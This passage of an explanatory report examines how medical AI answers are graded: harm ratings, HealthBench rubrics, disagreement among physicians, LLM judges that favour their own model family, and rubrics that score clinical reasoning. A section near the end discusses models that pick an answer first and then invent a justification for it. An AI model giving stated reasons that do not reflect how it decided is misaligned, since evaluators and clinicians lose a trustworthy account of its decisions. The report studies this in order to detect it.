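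Order, conditions and combinations matter as well. "Start antibiotics if the urine test is positive" is a different plan from "test the urine and start antibiotics", although both contain the same two actions. Two drugs can each be appropriate alone but dangerous together. Wu and colleagues account for equivalent alternatives and for cases where one action makes another unnecessary, but they acknowledge that real decisions are linked in more complex ways. After the item-by-item scoring, a specialist could check each complete plan only for dangerous combinations, which would take much less time than grading it from scratch.

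### Whether doctors agree more about harm

There is good reason to expect them to. Suppose ten urologists split evenly over whether surgery or an alpha-blocker is better for the man with the small prostate, but all ten rate both treatments 7 or higher. They are as divided as possible on which treatment is best, but they agree unanimously that each is appropriate. They disagree only about which benefits matter more.

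Rating every option doesn't help when the evidence is thin. Fitch and colleagues describe a study in which three separate panels rated the same scenarios for each of two procedures. The panels agreed well with each other on operations that restore blood flow to the heart, which had been studied in many good trials, but their agreement on hysterectomy was inadequate.

Ratings also depend on who sits on the panel. Doctors who perform a procedure consistently rate it highest, followed by specialists in related fields and then primary care doctors. Two or all three of NOHARM's raters were specialists, depending on the case, so a different mix might have moved some actions from appropriate to uncertain. Wu and colleagues add that the ratings reflect practice at academic medical centres.

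NOHARM's 95.5% agreement figure can't show whether doctors agree more about harm than about the best answer, because its raters weren't also asked to pick a best answer. A fair test would have the same doctors rate harm and pick the best answer for the same unscreened cases, and would correct both results for chance agreement.

Experts can also agree about harm and be wrong, but later evidence can sometimes check their judgment. In 1984 a RAND panel rated an operation that clears the arteries in the neck, when only one randomised trial of it existed. Six more trials followed over the next 14 years. Fitch and colleagues report that the trials confirmed the panel's ratings for 44 scenarios and refuted none. Those scenarios covered about 30% of the operations surgeons performed, and the panel's ratings for the other 70% remained untested.

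## Grading free-text answers against written criteria

NOHARM gives a plan no credit for a good idea that is missing from the list of rated actions. A rubric, a list of written criteria that a grader checks one at a time, is more flexible because any wording that satisfies a criterion earns its points. A criterion can also cover things that aren't actions, such as asking about a symptom or using plain language.

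The best-known medical rubrics belong to HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, it has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, about ten per conversation, and OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries. *Medmarks* reports that language models generated most of the conversations from situations that physicians had listed. Others came from physicians trying to provoke bad answers, or from health questions that people often type into Google. Physicians then wrote the criteria for each conversation.

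### The score of one response

Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. The grader, usually a language model, decides only whether the response meets it. The score for one conversation is:

score = points for all the criteria met / total of the positive points available

*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, a 2026 paper that uses the benchmark, describes the last step as averaging the scores of all conversations and setting the result to zero if it is negative. Every conversation counts equally, however many criteria it has.

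Suppose a parent writes that a six-week-old baby has a temperature of 38.5 °C and asks how much ibuprofen to give. A physician might write these criteria:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Says that a doctor must see the baby today | +10 |
| Tells the parent which signs mean calling an ambulance | +7 |
| Asks whether the baby is feeding normally | +4 |
| Uses plain language | +3 |
| Gives a dose of ibuprofen | −9 |

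A model replies that a baby this young with a fever needs to see a doctor today, that the parent should not give ibuprofen, and that they should call an ambulance if the baby gets worse. The reply meets the first and fourth criteria, for 13 of the 24 positive points. It contains no question about feeding. Graders could disagree about the second criterion, because one might accept "gets worse" as a sign while another might expect specific signs such as blue lips or trouble breathing. The reply scores 83% under the first reading and 54% under the second.

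These graders disagree about how much a parent needs to be told and what the physician who wrote the criterion meant, though they might agree completely about how to treat the baby. The number of points each criterion is worth is also a matter of opinion. If the physician had given the question about feeding 8 points instead of 4, the score from the more generous grader would fall from 83% to 71%.

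A rubric can also reintroduce a single correct answer without anyone noticing. Graders can credit several drugs under "recommends a suitable first-line antibiotic" but only one under "recommends nitrofurantoin". The narrower criterion is easier to grade consistently, so rubric writers who try to reduce disagreement between graders can end up penalising good answers.

### How often physicians disagree about a criterion

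HealthBench also has 34 consensus criteria, which apply to 3,671 of the conversations. They cover critical behaviour, such as sending a patient to emergency care, and several physicians validated each one. OpenAI then asked physicians to check real responses against these criteria, so researchers can measure how much physicians disagree on each criterion.

In February 2026, Borgohain and Mariathas analysed these 60,896 judgments, which 186 physicians had made on 29,511 cases. Each case was one response checked against one criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

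The physicians agreed on the other 77.5%, but much of that agreement could be chance, because they answered "met" 77% of the time. Two physicians answering at random at that rate would agree with probability 0.77² + 0.23² = 0.65. Kappa is therefore roughly (0.775 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.36, close to the 0.38 for the Glasgow intensive-care consultants. Breaking a judgment into small yes-or-no questions did not make these physicians unusually consistent.

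HealthBench's grader, GPT-4.1, had a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians' labels. Macro F1 averages two F1 scores, one for identifying the criteria that physicians marked as met and one for those they marked as not met. A grader that marked every criterion as met would agree with 77% of the physicians' labels but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44. Borgohain and Mariathas report that agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both between physicians and between GPT-4.1 and physicians. Those percentages are probably F1 scores, since raw agreement was higher.

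*Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians at least as often as the average physician did in five of HealthBench's seven themes, and was never in the bottom third. This is good evidence that replacing a physician with GPT-4.1 would not make grading on these criteria much less consistent. It is weaker evidence that the grades are right because, as with diagnoses, a grader that always gives the verdict most physicians would give will agree with them more often than they agree with one another.

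### What the disputes have in common

Borgohain and Mariathas coded each judgment as 1 for met and 0 for not met, then divided the variance by source:

| Source | Share of variance in the judgments |
|---|---|
| Which criterion it was | 15.8% |
| Which physician was grading | 2.4% |
| Everything else | 81.8% |

Level noise was only 2.4%, so few physicians were much stricter or more lenient than the rest. Seven had unusual grading patterns, but leaving out their votes reduced the rate of disputes by only 0.06 percentage points. The 15.8% arises because responses meet some criteria more often than others.

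The 81.8% that the analysis describes as pattern noise plus occasion noise includes real differences in response quality as well as disagreement, because the statistical model has no term for the response. Even if physicians always agreed, good responses would meet criteria that bad ones missed, and much of that variation would be counted in this share.

The rate of disputes allows a rough correction. When two physicians disagree, their judgments of 1 and 0 have a variance of 0.5. Disputes occur in 22.5% of cases, so disagreement about the same response contributes about 0.11 of the total variance of 0.18, or roughly 60%. About 20% comes from differences between responses that the choice of criterion doesn't explain.

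Borgohain and Mariathas also looked for features that predict disputes. The criterion explained only 3.6–6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Disputes were most common in conversations where the model needed to seek more context (30.0%) and least common in those about expressing uncertainty (19.2%). No two medical specialties differed significantly in how often disputes occurred. Software that used the length and wording of the text could barely tell disputed cases from undisputed ones.

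One feature did make a clear difference. A separate group of physicians had classified some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained:

| Kind of conversation | Cases | Disputed |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing information multiplied the odds of a dispute by 2.55, while genuine ambiguity multiplied them by only 1.01. The 95% confidence interval for genuine ambiguity was 0.82 to 1.25, so it could still have a modest effect in either direction.

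In the second result, physicians were judging whether a response met a criterion, so it does not show that they agree about ambiguous medical questions. Two doctors who would treat a patient differently can still agree that a response admitted the evidence was uncertain. Rubrics have this advantage as long as their criteria don't favor one treatment.

Missing information is harder to work around because graders fill the gaps with different guesses. Alternatively, incomplete conversations may have had different criteria, such as whether the response asked for the right details, and those criteria may be harder to judge.

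### What two graders per case can't show

In 94.1% of cases, exactly two physicians graded the response, so there was no majority when they disagreed. Nobody can tell from two conflicting grades whether a third physician would have found the answer obvious or the profession would be evenly split.

Two very different situations would produce the same number of disputes:

| | Disputes between two graders | Highest expected match with one physician |
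|---|---|---|
| In every case, 87% of physicians give one verdict and 13% the other | 22.5% | 87% |
| Physicians are unanimous in 55% of cases and evenly split in the other 45% | 22.5% | 77.5% |

In the first situation, most disputes could be careless mistakes, and a second review might resolve many of them. In the second, nearly half the criteria have no settled verdict, and no grader could do better than chance on them. The truth is probably somewhere in between, but the highest score a grader can reach differs by almost ten points between the two situations.

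No physician graded the same case twice, so the analysis can't separate a physician's settled view from a judgment that would have been different on another day. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that such inconsistency might account for 20–40% of the unexplained variance. They base this estimate on pathologists who often reversed their own readings of atypia, and reading atypia is a very different task from grading free-text answers.

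They conclude that the limit on agreement is "largely structural", partly because no feature they tested explained more than about 3% of the variation in disputes. That argument is weaker than it looks, because whether two graders disagree on a given case is mostly chance. Suppose every conversation with missing information had a 28% chance of a dispute, every other conversation had a 13% chance, and no other feature mattered. Missing information would still explain only about 3% of the variation, because the rest would depend on which two physicians graded each case.

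Supplying the missing details could prevent nearly a third of the disputes. In the conversations classified by uncertainty, physicians disputed about 19% of cases. That would fall to about 13% if the incomplete conversations, once completed, were disputed only as often as the others. This assumes that the missing details caused the disagreement. The remaining disputes may be structural, but the data can't show that. To find out, OpenAI could ask ten physicians to grade a few hundred of these cases and regrade some of them a month later.

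### Language models as judges

Few developers can afford to have physicians grade every response, so nearly all rubric scores come from an LLM judge. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) compared nine such judges with ten physicians. Five models answered 3,800 fill-in-the-blank questions from flashcards that German medical students use, and the physicians marked each answer correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise.

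All ten physicians marked the answers to 200 of the questions. Kappa between pairs of physicians averaged 0.61, much higher than the rough figure for HealthBench. The task was also much more closed, since most flashcards test a fact and the physicians could see the answer printed on the card.

| Compared with the physicians' majority | Kappa |
|---|---|
| A physician, against the other nine | 0.709 |
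| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.694 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.616 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.560 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.327 |

The best LLM judge was nearly as close to the majority as a typical physician was, but the weakest was much further from it. Describing a study's grader only as "an LLM judge" is therefore too vague.

The judges also differed from the physicians in how often they abstained. The typical physician abstained from 2.7% of judgments on the easiest questions and 13.7% on the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini never abstained in 19,000 judgments, though they were wrong often enough that they probably lacked the knowledge to judge every answer. When a judge never abstains, the evaluator can't use its abstentions to choose which answers to send to a physician.

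Four of the five models that both answered questions and judged answers rated their own answers more favourably than judges from other model families did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. In five of six comparisons, judges also favoured another model from their own family, by 4 to 12 points.

Some of this apparent favouritism may have other causes. Philipp and colleagues compared how different judges rated the same answers but did not adjust for each judge's general leniency, so a judge that scored every model's answers generously would appear to favour its own. A model that has learned a false fact will also state it in an answer and then mark it correct. Whatever the cause, developers who use their own model as the judge risk inflating their scores.

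### Whether a jury of models helps

Evaluators can combine several model judges into a jury. In MedHELM, a large set of medical tests for language models, Bedi and colleagues found an intraclass correlation of 0.47 between a jury of models and clinicians, compared with 0.43 between clinicians. Borgohain and Mariathas, who report the result, think the jury's figure is higher because the jury is more consistent, not because its judgment is better.

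That seems right, since a panel of clinicians would also gain from combining its scores. Both figures are low in absolute terms too.

Philipp and colleagues tried every jury of three, five or seven of their better judges. The best jury had five members and a kappa of 0.695, barely above the 0.694 for Gemini 3 Flash alone. Even that small advantage is probably exaggerated, because they chose the jury using the same 200 questions on which they measured it.

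### Similar agreement, different scores

Two judges can agree with physicians equally well and still give the same model very different scores. *MeditronFO* (2026), which describes a method for building clinical models, used Gemma-4-31B instead of GPT-4.1 to grade HealthBench. On the consensus criteria, Gemma agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another (macro F1 of 0.698 versus 0.672). But it scored OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 6.9 points higher than OpenAI had reported, and 11.6 points higher on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations.

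*MeditronFO* reports that Gemma was more lenient on the criteria that physicians had written for individual conversations. The check against physicians couldn't have revealed this because it covers only the 34 consensus criteria. Some of the gap may have another cause, since the published score came from a separate run of the model. Still, if a developer reports a seven-point improvement on HealthBench after switching graders, the model itself may not have improved.

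Good agreement on a shared set of criteria is not enough to validate a judge. Evaluators also need physicians to grade responses from each model in the comparison against a random sample of the other criteria.

### Current scores

OpenAI has since made a version for clinicians, HealthBench Professional. It uses realistic chats between clinicians and a model, again with criteria written by physicians, according to LLM Stats' *HealthBench Professional*. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gave these scores:

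| Model | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.1% |

OpenAI adjusted the scores for length because longer answers can meet more criteria. The original HealthBench had no such correction, which may partly explain why GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored physicians who wrote their own responses. OpenAI reported that result in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Although physicians had written the criteria, a doctor with ten minutes may write three good sentences, which can't cover ten criteria.

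The gap of 2.5 points between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 is too small to show which gives better medical advice. GPT-5.4, another OpenAI model, graded the Claude responses and presumably the others. In the German study, both small versions of GPT-5.4 rated another GPT model's answers at least 4 points higher than judges from other families did. The full-size GPT-5.4 may not share that bias, especially when given detailed criteria, but even a much smaller bias would matter here. The score for Claude Fable 5.1 also includes responses from Claude Opus 5, which OpenAI used when Fable 5.1 refused to answer.

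The 11-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash is more convincing, though scores from a judge that neither company made would be better evidence. These scores can't be compared with the 88.0% that GPT-5.2 received in the NYU study, which used the original benchmark and a panel of judges.

The same approach is spreading to subjects with fewer agreed standards. More than 80 licensed mental health experts helped develop the benchmark in OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), which includes conversations about everyday stress and difficult relationships. No test result or guideline can settle whether a reply to someone in an unhappy marriage was too directive, so agreement between graders will be especially important in such cases.

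### Grading the reasoning

HealthBench's criteria are specific to each conversation. Zhou and colleagues proposed a general rubric in November 2026 that clinicians could apply to any open decision, such as how to treat the 63-year-old man with lung cancer. The rubric scores each of six parts of the reasoning from 0 to 2.

Suppose a model recommends drug treatment, then surgery, then osimertinib. It cites the trial in which osimertinib lengthened survival, mentions the risks of an operation, and says that surgeons should confirm they can remove the tumour. It does not discuss chemotherapy and radiation or ask what the man wants. A clinician might score it like this:

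| Part of the reasoning | What earns 2 points | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Identifies the key gaps and how they affect the decision | 1 |
| Evidence | Considers its quality, limits and relevance to this patient | 1 |
| Options | Identifies and compares the reasonable alternatives | 0 or 1 |
| Risks and uncertainty | Balances the main risks, benefits and uncertainties | 1 |
| Patient's preferences | Builds the patient's goals into the decision | 0 |
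| Safety and guidelines | Checks the relevant limits and applies them | 1 |

The response gets 4 or 5 points out of 12. If the reference answer was surgery, an ordinary answer key would have given it full marks. A response that recommended chemotherapy and radiation could score 12 if it compared both plans, explained that the trials had enrolled different kinds of patients, and asked the man about his priorities.

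The score for options is uncertain because the published levels leave a gap. A response gets 0 if it presents one option "without justification" and 1 if it mentions alternatives without comparing them systematically. This response presents one option and justifies it, so it fits neither description, and two careful clinicians could easily score it differently.

Zhou and colleagues expect some disagreement, so they want at least two clinicians to practise on example answers, score each case separately, resolve their differences and report how well they agreed. They call the rubric preliminary and give no results from using it. Phrases such as "clinically reasonable" and "key information gaps" leave a lot to the grader's judgment.

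The total also counts only if the response passes a safety floor. A response that makes an unsafe recommendation or invents evidence fails, even if it would otherwise have scored 12. This is sensible, because good communication shouldn't make up for a dangerous dose. But it lets one yes-or-no judgment override all the others, and clinicians can disagree about that judgment too. The physician in the Macquarie study, for example, rated as safe some advice that the ChatGPT Health answer key counted as under-triage. If two graders disagreed like that, one could give a response a high score while the other failed it. It would be better to report each clinician's safety verdict separately than to have them settle on one.

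### Reasons invented afterwards

One objection to scoring the reasoning is that a model can choose an answer first and then write a persuasive justification. Zhou and colleagues accept that a written rationale doesn't prove how the model reached its decision, and recommend checking its sources and changing details of the case to see what happens.

Suppose a model recommends chemotherapy and radiation and gives the man's dread of an operation as the reason. An evaluator can test that reason by changing the case so that the man strongly prefers surgery. If the model still recommends chemotherapy and radiation but gives a different reason, the man's wishes probably had little effect on the first recommendation. When Chandak and colleagues reversed the values in their ethical dilemmas, the three models they tested this way usually kept the same recommendation.

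A model's stated reasons can be useful even if they didn't influence its recommendation. A doctor can check whether a cited trial exists and applies to the patient, and for a single decision, a sound argument may be enough. Such reasons are much less useful to an evaluator who wants to predict what the model will do with the next patient, because reasons that didn't influence one decision are a poor guide to another. A high score for reasoning should therefore count for more if the model's recommendations also change when its stated reasons change.

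### Matching steps instead of answers

A rubric can also reward a model for following one expert's approach. Some benchmarks divide a reference answer into steps and count how many the model includes. If the reference answer for the man with lung cancer was to give drug treatment, remove the tumour, examine the tissue and then prescribe osimertinib, a sound plan based on chemotherapy and radiation would miss most of the steps and score lower than it would under an answer key that accepted both plans.

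Zhou and colleagues raise this problem, and say that counting steps is useful when the steps are clinically necessary. Their rubric mostly avoids it because it doesn't name a treatment. But it still favors a style of answer that compares alternatives and discusses the patient's goals, which suits a decision that a cancer team will take days to make, but not an emergency. They intend the rubric only for open-ended decisions, so someone has to decide which cases qualify before grading begins.

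Developers can test a rubric for hidden preferences before using it on a model. They could ask a surgeon who favours operating and an oncologist who favours chemotherapy and radiation to write their best answers to the same case, then have other clinicians grade both answers with the rubric without knowing who wrote them. If both answers are sound but only one can score well, the rubric still accepts only one answer as correct.
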